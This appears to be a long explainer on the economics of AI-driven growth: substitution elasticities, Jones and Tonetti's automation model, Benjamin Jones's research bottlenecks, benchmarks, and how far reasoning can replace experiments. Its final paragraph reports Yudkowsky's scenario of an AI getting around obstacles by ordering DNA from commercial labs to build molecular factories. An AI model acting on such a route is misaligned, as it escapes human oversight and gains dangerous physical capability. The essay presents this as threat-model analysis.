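Most estimates of σ between industries are below 1, but they depend on how an industry's output is defined. In *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, Berthold Herrendorf, Richard Rogerson and Ákos Valentinyi (2013) divided US consumption into agriculture, manufacturing and services. They found that σ was about 0.85 when they sorted consumption by the final products households buy, and close to zero when they sorted it by the industry that did the work. A family can replace a restaurant meal with food from a shop, but both contain farming, transport and retailing in amounts that are hard to change.

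Firms also have little flexibility, at least in the short run. Enghin Atalay's *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?* (2017) estimated that the elasticity of substitution among the goods a firm buys from different industries is close to zero. Baqaee and Farhi's main calculations therefore use 0.9 for households choosing among products and almost zero for firms choosing among suppliers. No single σ describes the economy, and a slow supplier with no substitutes can be a nearly absolute limit even when consumers are flexible.

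Baumol's effect is also easy to confuse with the effect of rising incomes, because people spend a larger share of their income on services as they get richer, whatever happens to prices. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-Run Income and Price Effects*, attributed most of the shift between sectors to rising incomes, although they too found a σ well below 1. So the growing share of spending that goes to health care and education is weaker evidence for bottlenecks than it looks.

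Models of AI need the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which nobody has measured directly, so Jones and Tonetti work from estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. When wages rise, firms use more machine-made tasks relative to human ones, and they also hand some human tasks over to machines. The estimates capture both responses, but σ covers only the first, so they should be an upper limit on σ. A survey of these estimates suggests an average of 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

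A more direct check is computers' share of income, because if tasks are complements, the share that goes to a rapidly improving machine should fall. By their figures, the share of US business income paid to owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. (Jones (2025), in the talk *AI and Economic Growth*, gave lower levels but the same peak and decline.) Computers took over many new tasks in those years, which should have raised their share, so the fall is fairly good evidence that σ is below 1. The fall doesn't show how far below 1 σ is, and the data largely predate the boom in AI data centres.

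### How much of past growth came from automation?

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet arrived. Computing power has grown by a factor of about 100 million since the early 1970s with no visible effect on that rate. Charles Jones suggests that each great invention may have been needed just to keep growth from slowing. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, he and Christopher Tonetti ask how much of this growth depended on giving more tasks to machines.

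Their model treats the US private business sector as a large collection of tasks. For each task, firms use either people or machines, whichever costs less. Automation is the point at which the machine becomes the cheaper option. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than a person would have. TFP growth is therefore

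TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline is how fast people improve at the tasks they do, plus any general gains, such as better management. The lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year. As machines improve at the tasks they already do, capital's share of income falls, and it recovers as machines take over new tasks. These effects have roughly offset each other, with capital's share at 35% in 1950 and 42% in 2023.

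Neither the baseline nor the lead appears in official statistics, so Jones and Tonetti infer them in three steps for the period 1950–2023:

1. Output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year.
2. The tasks left to people shrank by 1.7% a year. With σ at 0.3, crowding the same workers onto fewer tasks raises their adjusted productivity by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4% a year. That leaves a baseline of −0.1%.
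3. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so machines must have supplied about 1.3 points. With a share of about 35%, they needed a lead of at least 3.6 points a year (from unrounded figures).

The second step relies on the assumption that the tasks machines take over are, on average, at least as labour-intensive as those that remain. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what is easy for machines, such as long calculations, is hard for people, and vice versa. The assumption seems reasonable, and economists could test it.

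Jones and Tonetti's main result is that at least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had improved as they did but firms could use them only for the third of tasks that were automated in 1950. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. When machines improve on a fixed set of tasks, the slower-improving tasks limit the gains, and most growth came from using machines for more tasks. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed 50% to 57% of TFP growth in software, retailing and motor vehicles, but only 20% in computer manufacturing, because baseline growth there was up to 9% a year. The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as quickly with fewer uses for them, which Jones and Tonetti accept is unlikely.

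The results depend on the 1.7% figure, which comes from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti asked its Deep Research tool to list tasks that each sector has needed since 1950, then to estimate what percentage of each was automated at successive dates. They took the plain average, which rises from 33% of tasks in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They call this their "heroic measurement" and, in an earlier draft, called it the key "weak link" in the results.

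The results are fragile. If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' minimum lead drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Machines with a 35% share and a lead of 0.1 add less than 0.04 points a year, so the minimum loss from freezing automation falls from 87% of TFP growth to about 3%, though the true loss could still be larger. The results also depend on σ. In their January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti took σ = 0.5 as their baseline and found a loss of 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen. Their alternatives ran from 45% at σ = 0 to 284% at σ = 0.75. Markus' Academy's summary of their February seminar, also titled *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), gives the loss as "around half". The 87% figure is far too precise, although it seems likely on other grounds that automation was important to past growth.

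New products are also hard to fit into the model, because its list of tasks is fixed and the instructions given to ChatGPT excluded any task that did not exist in 1950. If tasks are complements, adding one to the list can only create another potential weak link, so Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks. A satellite-guided tractor is a new way to till soil, but it is harder to say which task from 1950 a brain scan or a video game performs. People value new products for their own sake, so leaving them out may make the model understate growth. It also probably makes automation look faster than it was, because new products bring new work for people, such as programming. Jones and Tonetti tried a version with new varieties of goods and report that many predictions stayed the same.

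### What unlimited productivity would be worth

The model also gives the value of an extreme advance. Suppose AI performs some tasks with infinite productivity, and those tasks now account for a share s of spending. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is the ceiling of the generalized mean, with spending shares as the weights. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. At σ = 1/2, infinitely productive software would therefore raise GDP by about 2%, once. Other values of s and σ give these gains:

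| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | A third of GDP | Half of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, or half of what the economy pays to labour. They report a gain of 18% at σ = 0.3, slightly less than the formula gives. Jones gives 19% for all cognitive work in the essay he published in the summer, according to Conversable Economist.

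The formula behind these gains holds the output of all other tasks constant, so it assumes that the people who used to do the automated work contribute nothing afterwards. If they could move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, those tasks would have 50% more workers and equipment, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 78% instead of 19%. Retraining on that scale is implausible within a few years, but it is roughly what happened over decades, and Jones and Tonetti's own account of the past relies on workers moving to the tasks that machines could not do. The 18% figure is therefore best read as a short-run estimate.

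Both numbers also leave out the effect on research. Infinitely productive software would speed up the discovery of everything else, and Jones and Tonetti had to simulate the economy over time to include that effect.

### Two simulations

In the simulations, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. New ideas make machines better at every task and people slightly better. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending. Diminishing returns to research and the weak links slow this "flywheel". The two versions of the model differ mainly in how fast machines improve.

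The first version assumes past trends continue, with the machines' lead at 3.6 points a year. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and by 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. The second version gives every industry the 9.5-point lead that machines have had in computer manufacturing. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model is no longer useful by then.

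Jones and Tonetti ran each version under three assumptions about the distant future: that machines eventually do everything, that 3% of tasks always need people, or that the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the first version, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years because there are many other weak links to deal with first. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything, but if 3% of tasks still need people, it eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. If the human share of tasks only approaches zero, people still keep nearly two-thirds of all income. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2025) attribute this to Baumol's logic, because those last tasks are scarce and essential.

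In the very long run, the economy grows at the pace of its slowest part if that part can never be automated. For most of this century, growth in the model behaves more like a weighted sum whose weights change slowly.

Whether growth explodes in the intermediate case depends on the strength of the flywheel, which the paper summarises in one number. Growth explodes if the number is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. The two versions give 0.95 and 2.06. The paper's approximate formula puts the threshold at an automation rate of about 1.75% of remaining tasks a year, compared with ChatGPT's estimate of 1.7%. We clearly can't tell from the data whether the economy is above or below the threshold. This uncertainty matters less because an economy slightly above the threshold takes a very long time to explode. The January slides put the number at 1.4 and the explosion 178 years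 away.

The slow version has been fairly stable across drafts, with a gain by 2060 of 19% in the January draft and 13% in the March draft. The fast version has become faster. In slides that Jones presented in May 2026, under the heading "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13%.

### Objections to slow growth

Dominic Coey (2026), responding to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers it a reasonable account of the past but sees nothing in it specific to AI. In the model, one stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks together. Coey argues that in reality firms would have strong incentives to aim their research at bottlenecks. This is Rosenberg's point about machine tools, and it is a good one. However, firms also aimed at bottlenecks throughout 1950–2023, so the measured automation rate already reflects their efforts. Coey's objection would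 change the forecast if AI made bottlenecks easier to remove than they used to be. That is possible, but it needs separate evidence.

Coey also suggests that AI may change numbers the model treats as permanent. Jones and Tonetti assume that research gets steeply harder as knowledge accumulates, but AI that can search and combine earlier work might weaken this effect. AI might also improve itself faster than it improves other machines, which the model cannot represent because it puts all ideas into one stock. He also proposes adding "digital workers" who accumulate through investment. This would change less than it seems to, because the model already has machines that completely replace people at a task. How many tasks those machines can do remains an open question. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and doesn't offer one.

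In July 2026 the blog Bayesian Investor made a more specific objection. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Jones and Tonetti say that for several decades people will probably still do work such as rewiring a renovated building and helping a confused patient through the night. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth. This would not show up in past data, because systems whose learning carries over from one task to another are only about a decade old and the data end between 2017 and 2023.

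If he is right about robots, the model also predicts explosive growth, since growth in the model explodes once machines can do everything. The disagreement is about when machines will reach that point. Jones points out that automating driving, a single task, has taken more than 20 years since self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005. A robot that could learn any job would not have to repeat that process for each one, but nobody has yet demonstrated such a robot.

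σ would still matter once the weak links are no longer human, contrary to the blogger's further claim. He expects energy to be among the next limits, and Conversable Economist adds land and natural resources. Energy will be a mild limit if robots can build power stations quickly, but it may be a severe one if a lack of materials or suitable land holds up construction. Either way, σ determines how much the economy gains before the limit eases.

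Past values of σ may also not apply to highly capable AI, because they come from decades in which machines gradually became cheaper than people at particular tasks. An AI that can do nearly any office job might let firms redesign their work around it and eliminate tasks that now look essential, which would raise the effective σ. But a million-fold gap between the economy's fastest and slowest tasks might also create bottlenecks that never mattered before, as happened with electricity supply. A σ of 0.3 reflects neither possibility. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

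### Recent productivity figures

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, November 2026). That is faster than the roughly 1.5% typical between 2007 and 2019, and close to the average since the late 1940s.

The figure is evidence against the claim that the whole economy already behaves like the computer industry, because growth in that simulation starts at 4.2% a year, twice the current rate. It is much weaker evidence for or against the slow simulation, where AI and other automation add an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth up to 2060, and less at first. Ordinary fluctuations in productivity are larger than that. EIG's *Understanding AI and productivity* likewise concludes that economy-wide data cannot yet establish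 whether AI is having an effect. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker, so heavy spending on data centres can raise it without any gain in TFP.

The figure also cannot show that AI is making little progress in particular fields. If software had become infinitely productive over the past decade, it would have added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to growth with σ between 0.3 and 0.5, not counting any effect on research. Nobody could have detected that increase in the national statistics.

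## How much can AI speed up a field when it does only part of the research?

Cheaper software raises output once, but a tool that speeds up research raises growth for as long as the effect lasts. The size of the speed-up depends on how much of the research the tool can do. Benjamin Jones modeled this for a single field by dividing its research into tasks. In his model, AI is one of many research machines, along with microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators.

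### Tasks, machines and a fixed budget

Let Z be the outcome that the field is trying to improve, such as survival with a particular cancer. The improvement in Z per year is

improvement = k × Zᵠ × R

where k is a constant and φ (phi) measures whether research gets easier or harder as the field advances. R is the generalized mean of the outputs of all the research tasks. Jones calls the exponent of this mean θ, and it is the same number as p.

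A task's output is the number of people or machines working on it, multiplied by their productivity. People can do every task and are equally productive at all of them. Machines can do only some tasks, and a laboratory uses them only where they produce more per pound than people do. The laboratory divides its fixed budget to make R as large as possible.

When p is −1, the best plan spends on each task in proportion to the square root of its cost per unit of output. A task that costs four times as much per unit as another therefore gets twice as much money. Progress per pound depends on the automated share a, the machines' average cost advantage over people C, and p. Compared with a laboratory that has no machines, progress at p = −1 is faster by a factor of

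1 / (a/√C + 1 − a)²

Suppose machines do half the tasks and produce four times as much per pound as people. The bracket is then 0.25 + 0.5, or 0.75, and the laboratory progresses 1.8 times as fast as it would without machines. Machines account for 0.25 of the 0.75, so a third of the spending goes to them. Jones starts most of his examples from this position. Spending a third on machines is realistic, since labour makes up about two-thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics, but the assumption that machines do half the tasks is only an illustration.

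### Better machines at the same tasks

For small improvements, the model gives a weighted sum. If machines account for a third of spending and become 1% better, progress speeds up by about 0.33%. Jones offers such results as a way to measure what Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". The returns diminish as machines improve, because laboratories then spend a smaller share of their money on them. Machines ten times better make progress 1.7 times as fast, machines a hundred times better make it 2.0 times as fast, and infinitely good machines would make it 2.25 times as fast.

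The ceiling of 2.25 is the product of two gains of 1.5 times each. Under the harmonic mean, progress is the reciprocal of a sum with one term for each task, and when the budget is divided optimally, each task's share of that sum equals its share of spending. The machines' tasks account for a third of both, so infinitely good machines remove a third of the sum, which multiplies progress by 1.5. Those tasks now cost nothing, so the laboratory can move their third of the budget to the human tasks. Funding for the human tasks rises from two-thirds of the budget to all of it, which multiplies progress by 1.5 again.

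That second gain requires the laboratory to hire 50% more equally good researchers at the same wage. Jones takes wages as given because research is only about 3% of the economy. This is reasonable for one laboratory, which can recruit from others, but much less so for a whole field, since the supply of trained cancer biologists doesn't depend on research's share of GDP. If the extra money only raises salaries, the ceiling is 1.5.

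AI also can't replace all the other machines. If it performs only half of the machine tasks and the rest stay as they are, infinitely good AI removes a sixth of the sum instead of a third. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44.

### Taking over human tasks

AI can also speed up a field by doing tasks that people do now. The gain depends on how cost-effective the machines are. If they took over every human task in the example and kept their fourfold cost advantage, progress would be 2.25 times as fast, the same gain as if they became infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Full automation would add nothing if the machines were only as cost-effective as people.

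Much larger gains require AI to take over human tasks and become very good at them. With p at −1, the ceiling is 1 divided by the square of the share of today's budget that goes to tasks AI doesn't do. People now receive two-thirds of the budget. If AI does 25% of their tasks, the remaining ones account for half of today's budget, and the ceiling is 4. If AI does 90%, the remaining ones account for a fifteenth, and the ceiling is 225.

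These ceilings rely on several assumptions, and the same formula gives the cost of dropping each one:

| Human tasks AI takes over | Jones's ceiling | No new researchers | No new researchers, and nobody can change tasks | Half of the machine tasks don't improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.7 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 150 | 15 | 18 |

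Hiring makes little difference to the largest figure, because AI frees so many researchers that the laboratory hardly needs new ones. But the freed researchers have to be useful elsewhere. A chemist whose modelling work disappears must be as good at running clinical trials as the people who already run them. The last column is probably closest to an experimental science, where telescopes, reactors and animal houses don't improve just because AI does. Jones notes that such equipment would make the large multiples harder to reach, and in this example it lowers the multiple from 225 to 18.

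Jones defines *transformative AI* as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by a factor of about 10 to 20. With p at −1, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the tasks left to people account for less than 32% of today's budget, since 1/0.32² is about 10. People's tasks account for 67% now, so AI has to take over slightly more than half of them. Smarter AI cannot lower this threshold, because the ceiling is already calculated for AI that does its own tasks perfectly and for free.

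Beyond the threshold, the productivity gain needed from machines falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. If AI takes over 60% of human tasks, machines must become about 100 times more productive to reach the tenfold speed-up. At 80% they must become about ten times more productive, and at 100% about 4.4 times. An AI company that wants to speed up a field should therefore care more about the range of tasks its systems can do than about improving them at tasks they already do well.

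The threshold rises from about 30% of human tasks when p is −0.5 to 85% under the slowest-task rule. It would be about 70% if tasks within research were as hard to substitute for one another as Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks across the whole economy, with σ at 0.3. It also rises from about 50% to 78% if half of the machine tasks don't improve.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar division for AI research itself. A more efficient AI does more research per unit of computing power, while a more capable one leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. In the paper's model, each 1% advance in technology raises efficiency by one fixed percentage and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by another. The model holds the numbers of researchers and computers fixed, which removes Jones's assumption about hiring. When σ is 0.5, halving the human-only share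 still quadruples the ceiling, because the same researchers concentrate on half as many tasks. Greater efficiency only brings research closer to the existing ceiling. However, the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could also be a bottleneck.

These multiples all describe the speed-up while Z is still at its starting level. Jones cites evidence that the same research effort produces slower percentage growth as a field advances, both in the whole economy and in chips. If each doubling of Z halves the growth from the same effort, then after a tenfold speed-up, growth returns to its original rate by the time Z has risen tenfold, unless AI keeps improving or the field gets more money.

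Even a modest speed-up would matter if it lasted. Jones notes that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would rise nearly fiftyfold in 150 years instead of about fifteenfold. The higher growth rate is 1.44 times the lower one, which matches the speed-up in his example of AI that does half of the machine tasks. But a one-time improvement in AI could not sustain the higher rate for 150 years if research gets harder in the way he describes.

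### How strong are bottlenecks within research?

The value p = −1 comes mainly from a study of people, *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, 2019), which covers 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. Ahmadpoor and Jones followed researchers and inventors from team to team to estimate a citation index for each person, then looked for the type of average that best predicts a team's citations from its members' indices. For a team of two with indices of 100 and 10, the arithmetic mean predicts a score of 55 and the harmonic mean predicts 18. Jones reports that p was below zero in all the hundreds of fields they analysed separately, and about −1 in the median field.

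This is good evidence that weaker team members hold back joint work, but only indirect evidence about machines. A well-cited professor might write with students mainly on small projects, which would get few citations even without a bottleneck. The indices also describe people, each of whom may do many tasks. If team members put more effort into whatever the team does badly, the weakest task must limit output more than the harmonic mean suggests. In the laboratory with two tasks, for example, shifting the budget between them turned a strict minimum into a harmonic mean.

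Past automation provides a rougher test. In his talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones says that statistical software runs a regression on a million observations in seconds, a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand. Data analysis is a large part of economists' work, yet he sees no sign that economics progressed ten times faster once they had the software. For many questions, economists still lack the right concepts or a way to separate cause from coincidence.

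The expected effect depends on p. Suppose a tenth of the budget in economics went to calculation, and calculation then became 100 million times cheaper, roughly in line with the growth of computing power since the early 1970s. Economics would progress 6.3 times as fast under the geometric mean, but only 1.2 times as fast with p at −1. Nobody measures the rate of progress in economics, but economists would probably have noticed a sixfold increase. This argument makes a p near zero unlikely, but we can't use it to distinguish −1 from −3.

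Jones summarises a similar point about particle physics that the economist Bronwyn Hall made in her discussion of the paper. Computers transformed some of the field's key tasks, but people still perform a large share of the important ones. New tools may also create new tasks for people, so the automated share can stay flat even as machines take over old ones. Jones's model can't represent this directly because its list of tasks is fixed.

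Jones also suggests asking whether a failure at any one step ruins the whole project. If it does, p cannot be above zero, because a generalized mean falls to zero with any single input only if p is zero or negative. This rules out the weighted sum for rockets and most drugs. The test doesn't establish a ceiling, since the geometric mean (p = 0) also falls to zero with any single input but has no ceiling.

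*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ between researchers and computing power at four AI developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 annual observations from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If firms responded by buying much more of it per employee, one can easily substitute for the other.

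They got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing power. When they measured it in raw calculations, σ was 2.6, so a shortage of computers would not hold back a firm with enough researchers. But AI models grew, and an experiment on a model near the largest size became more expensive even as each calculation got cheaper. When they counted such experiments instead, σ was −0.1. σ can't be negative in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments a strict bottleneck.

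Neither estimate is reliable. The researchers had no data on how much computing each firm used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the firm used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a firm could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings inconclusive and proposes that AI companies randomly vary the staff and computing power given to research projects, or ask managers how they would trade one for the other.

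Other modelers simply choose a value. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, assume that σ between scientists and computing power is 1, so cheap computing can make up for scarce scientists without limit. They acknowledge that if scientists are harder to replace, it may be best to spend more on hiring them. Jones's −1 is a sensible working value for p, but most of the evidence for it concerns co-authors, and his results for AI depend heavily on it.

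### Which fields gain most?

Fields differ most in how much of their work a computer can do. Reasoning makes up nearly all the tasks in pure mathematics and software design, so Jones expects very capable AI to speed up progress enormously there. Experiments make up a large share of the work in drug development and particle physics, and he expects modest gains in those fields. The speedup also depends on how broadly one defines the outcome. AlphaFold does almost all the work of finding a protein's shape, but only one of the many steps in developing a new cancer drug. In a similar task-based model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, the returns to AI also vary between fields, with data-rich parts of biology at one end and areas of physics with few unexplained results at the other.

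Karthik Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), tried to put numbers on such differences. Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, sorts whatever slows a field down into five categories:

- deep thinking, such as a new theory or an idea for a catalyst
- routine work, such as cleaning data and writing simple code
- experiments and data collection
- buildings, equipment and capital
- verification and regulation.

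He expects AI to speed up mainly the thinking and the routine work, along with parts of experimentation and verification. He applies Amdahl's law to the share of the work that AI can address. For mathematics he suggests 90%, which caps the speedup at 10 times. For commercial aviation he suggests 30%, which caps it at 1.4 times, because manufacturers still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of tests, satisfy regulators and set up factories. He gives no figure for drugs, but notes that although AI might design a candidate in hours, synthesis and testing in mice and people would still take years.

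The percentages are his guesses, and errors in them matter far more in some fields than in others. Raising the share in mathematics from 90% to 95% would double the ceiling from 10 to 20, while raising the share in aviation from 30% to 35% would lift it only from 1.4 to 1.5. So even without knowing whether mathematics speeds up five times or fifty, we can be fairly confident that it gains more than aviation and that aviation gains little.

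Amdahl's law also ignores the budget that automation frees up. If Duraisamy's percentages were shares of spending, Jones's model would square both ceilings, raising them to 100 for mathematics and 2.0 for aviation. A figure above 10 is plausible for mathematics because mathematicians can switch from checking proofs to choosing problems. In aviation, 1.4 is probably a better guide than 2.0, because extra money would pay for more test aircraft but could not shorten a thousand-hour test.

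Duraisamy expects the shares to shift if AI crosses some threshold of ability, and he doesn't rule out that AI could create tools that remove physical bottlenecks. His categories also overlap. AI sped up weather forecasting, one of its clearest successes in science, only after people had spent more than 50 years working on simulations and on ways to combine readings from many sensors.

### What benchmarks can measure

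AI developers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Jones argues that benchmarks could replace guesses about the automated share if researchers designed them around a real outcome. They would proceed in four steps:

1. Choose an outcome and list all the tasks that people do to reach it.
2. For each task, measure how many correct results AI and people each produce per pound. Dividing one by the other gives AI's cost advantage.
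3. Count the tasks where AI is both reliable and cheaper. Their share of the total is the automated share.
4. Vary the effort or the tools on some tasks at random and see how much the final outcome changes. This gives p.

PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, comes close to the first three steps. It tests whether AI can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system at the time succeeded at 21% of them. If each task had cost people the same, and AI had done its 21% instantly and for free, replication would have gone at most 1.6 times as fast under Jones's formula with p at −1. Models have improved greatly since then, so anyone who uses the method has to keep repeating the measurement.

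Most benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, an arithmetic mean that suits exams because one wrong answer doesn't affect the marks for the others. But in a project of 50 steps that all have to be right, a system that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds only 36% of the time. Laboratories respond by adding checks, which limit the speed-up if only people can do them. An AI that can reliably verify its own work might therefore speed up research more than one with better ideas.

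A list of tasks also needs weights. PaperBench starts from a finished paper, so it leaves out the choice of what to study, and the 21% applies to replication rather than to machine-learning research as a whole. Spending data would help set the weights, because in Jones's model the share of the budget spent on AI equals the gain in progress from a 1% improvement in AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

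### Averaging down twice

A tenfold speed-up in one field produces far less than a tenfold speed-up in the economy, because there are bottlenecks across both tasks and fields. Jones also calls this double bottleneck a "double averaging down" problem. To be transformative in his sense, AI would have to overcome the bottlenecks in a large share of all fields.

Suppose every field grows by 2% a year before AI arrives, and the harmonic mean applies across fields as well as tasks. In one group of fields, which accounts for half of all spending, AI then takes over half of the human tasks and does them perfectly. Growth in these fields rises ninefold, to 18% a year. In the other fields, AI does only half of the machine tasks, and growth rises by a factor of 1.44, to 2.9%.

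The economy's growth jumps to about 10.4% at first, the simple average of the two groups' growth rates. As the fast fields outgrow the slow ones, their weight in the average shrinks. The economy grows by 5.9% a year after ten years and by 3.8% after 20, even if research in the fast fields never gets harder. If workers and equipment can move freely into the slow fields, growth after 20 years is 5.9% instead of 3.8%.

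Jones sees the same pattern in health. A person depends on many organs, and the failure of any one can be fatal. If AI sped up research on heart disease tenfold but didn't speed up research on dementia or cancer, people would live longer, but most would eventually die of dementia or cancer.

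## How much can be discovered by reasoning, without new experiments?

In calculating his ceilings, Benjamin Jones assumes that a field always needs the same mix of tasks. If a cancer drug always needs the same trials, faster reasoning won't reduce the years they take. But a laboratory that reasons well might need fewer experiments or find quicker ones, which would raise the ceiling. Many people who expect AI to speed up science enormously are counting on this, while their critics doubt that better reasoning can save much experimental time. In the economists' terms, they disagree about σ between thinking and experimenting within a field, which measures how easily one can substitute for the other.

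### Where the time goes

Researchers spend their time thinking, building apparatus, running it and waiting for natural processes. Extra equipment shortens the time spent running experiments, but not the time spent waiting. A laboratory with twice as many incubators can grow twice as many cell cultures, but each culture still takes a week. A treatment for a slowly progressing disease might take ten years to develop, with each part of the work starting when the previous one ends.

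| Part of the project | Years now | With instant thought | With instant thought and better experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Building apparatus | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Running it | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Waiting for nature | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 3 |

If only the thinking became instant, the project would go 1.25 times as fast, according to Amdahl's law. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that physics allows minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours. But in this project, a mind 100 times faster would already cut the two years of thinking to about a week.

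In the last column, the researchers also use reasoning to simplify the apparatus, run experiments side by side and find a sign of recovery that appears after one year instead of four. The project is then 3.3 times as fast. Most of the benefit of better thinking therefore comes from its effect on the experiments.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took almost no time to design. The company settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence about two days after the virus's genome became public in January 2020. US regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after eleven months of manufacturing and trials.

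### The case that thought goes far

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about superintelligent AI since the 1990s, makes the argument in a story, *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards, stars begin to flicker, one each second. After a month and a half, astronomers have recorded about 4.2 million bits, which seem to encode a picture. Physicists have ten years to study it before the next one arrives, and by the third picture they understand much of the physics of the world the pictures show.

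Yudkowsky argues that people extract very little of the information in their observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. Three frames are the minimum that can reveal acceleration. He accepts that information theory sets a limit, since a yes-or-no observation can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but he argues that science is nowhere near that limit.

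Good design can greatly reduce the number of tests an experiment needs. If one of 1,024 samples is contaminated, testing them one at a time could take more than a thousand tests. Testing pooled samples takes only ten, because each test can halve the number of candidates, and halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. The laboratory can run all ten tests at once if it numbers the samples in binary from 0 to 1,023 and makes one pool for each digit, containing every sample with a 1 in that position. The results give the digits of the contaminated sample's number, with 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one.

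No strategy could guarantee an answer with only nine tests. The method also depends on knowing that exactly one sample is contaminated and that the test is never wrong, conditions biologists can rarely count on.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book in 2025, and *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also from its online supplement, lists six ways to use thought in place of experiments:

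- notice that existing data, or a simulation, already contain the answer
- find a faster test that is about as reliable
- run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel and combine the results
- run many complicated tests at once and untangle the data afterwards
- build devices that experiment faster, such as a single bacterium that makes all the drugs to be tested
- build something that will work whichever of the ten best guesses is right, and skip the test.

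The best evidence that thought can replace some testing is how engineers work when tests are expensive. Software engineers release programs that half work and fix whatever breaks, whereas engineers who build space probes think for years first and pack in as many instruments as they can. Thought doesn't replace all testing, since probes still go through long tests on the ground and some fail anyway.

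The supplement's other example, the Human Genome Project, is weaker. Its scientists kept improving their methods and equipment and mapped most of the genome in the final two years. But the project still took 13 years instead of the planned 15 and cost $2.7 billion instead of $3 billion, a modest gain for a large group of very able people.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, adds that intelligent agents try to get around obstacles. An AI that had to wait for a laboratory would look for another route, whereas a pile of uranium does nothing to stop engineers from inserting a rod to slow its reaction. In one of his scenarios, an AI works out how to predict protein structures. It then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and builds molecular factories from the proteins they send back.

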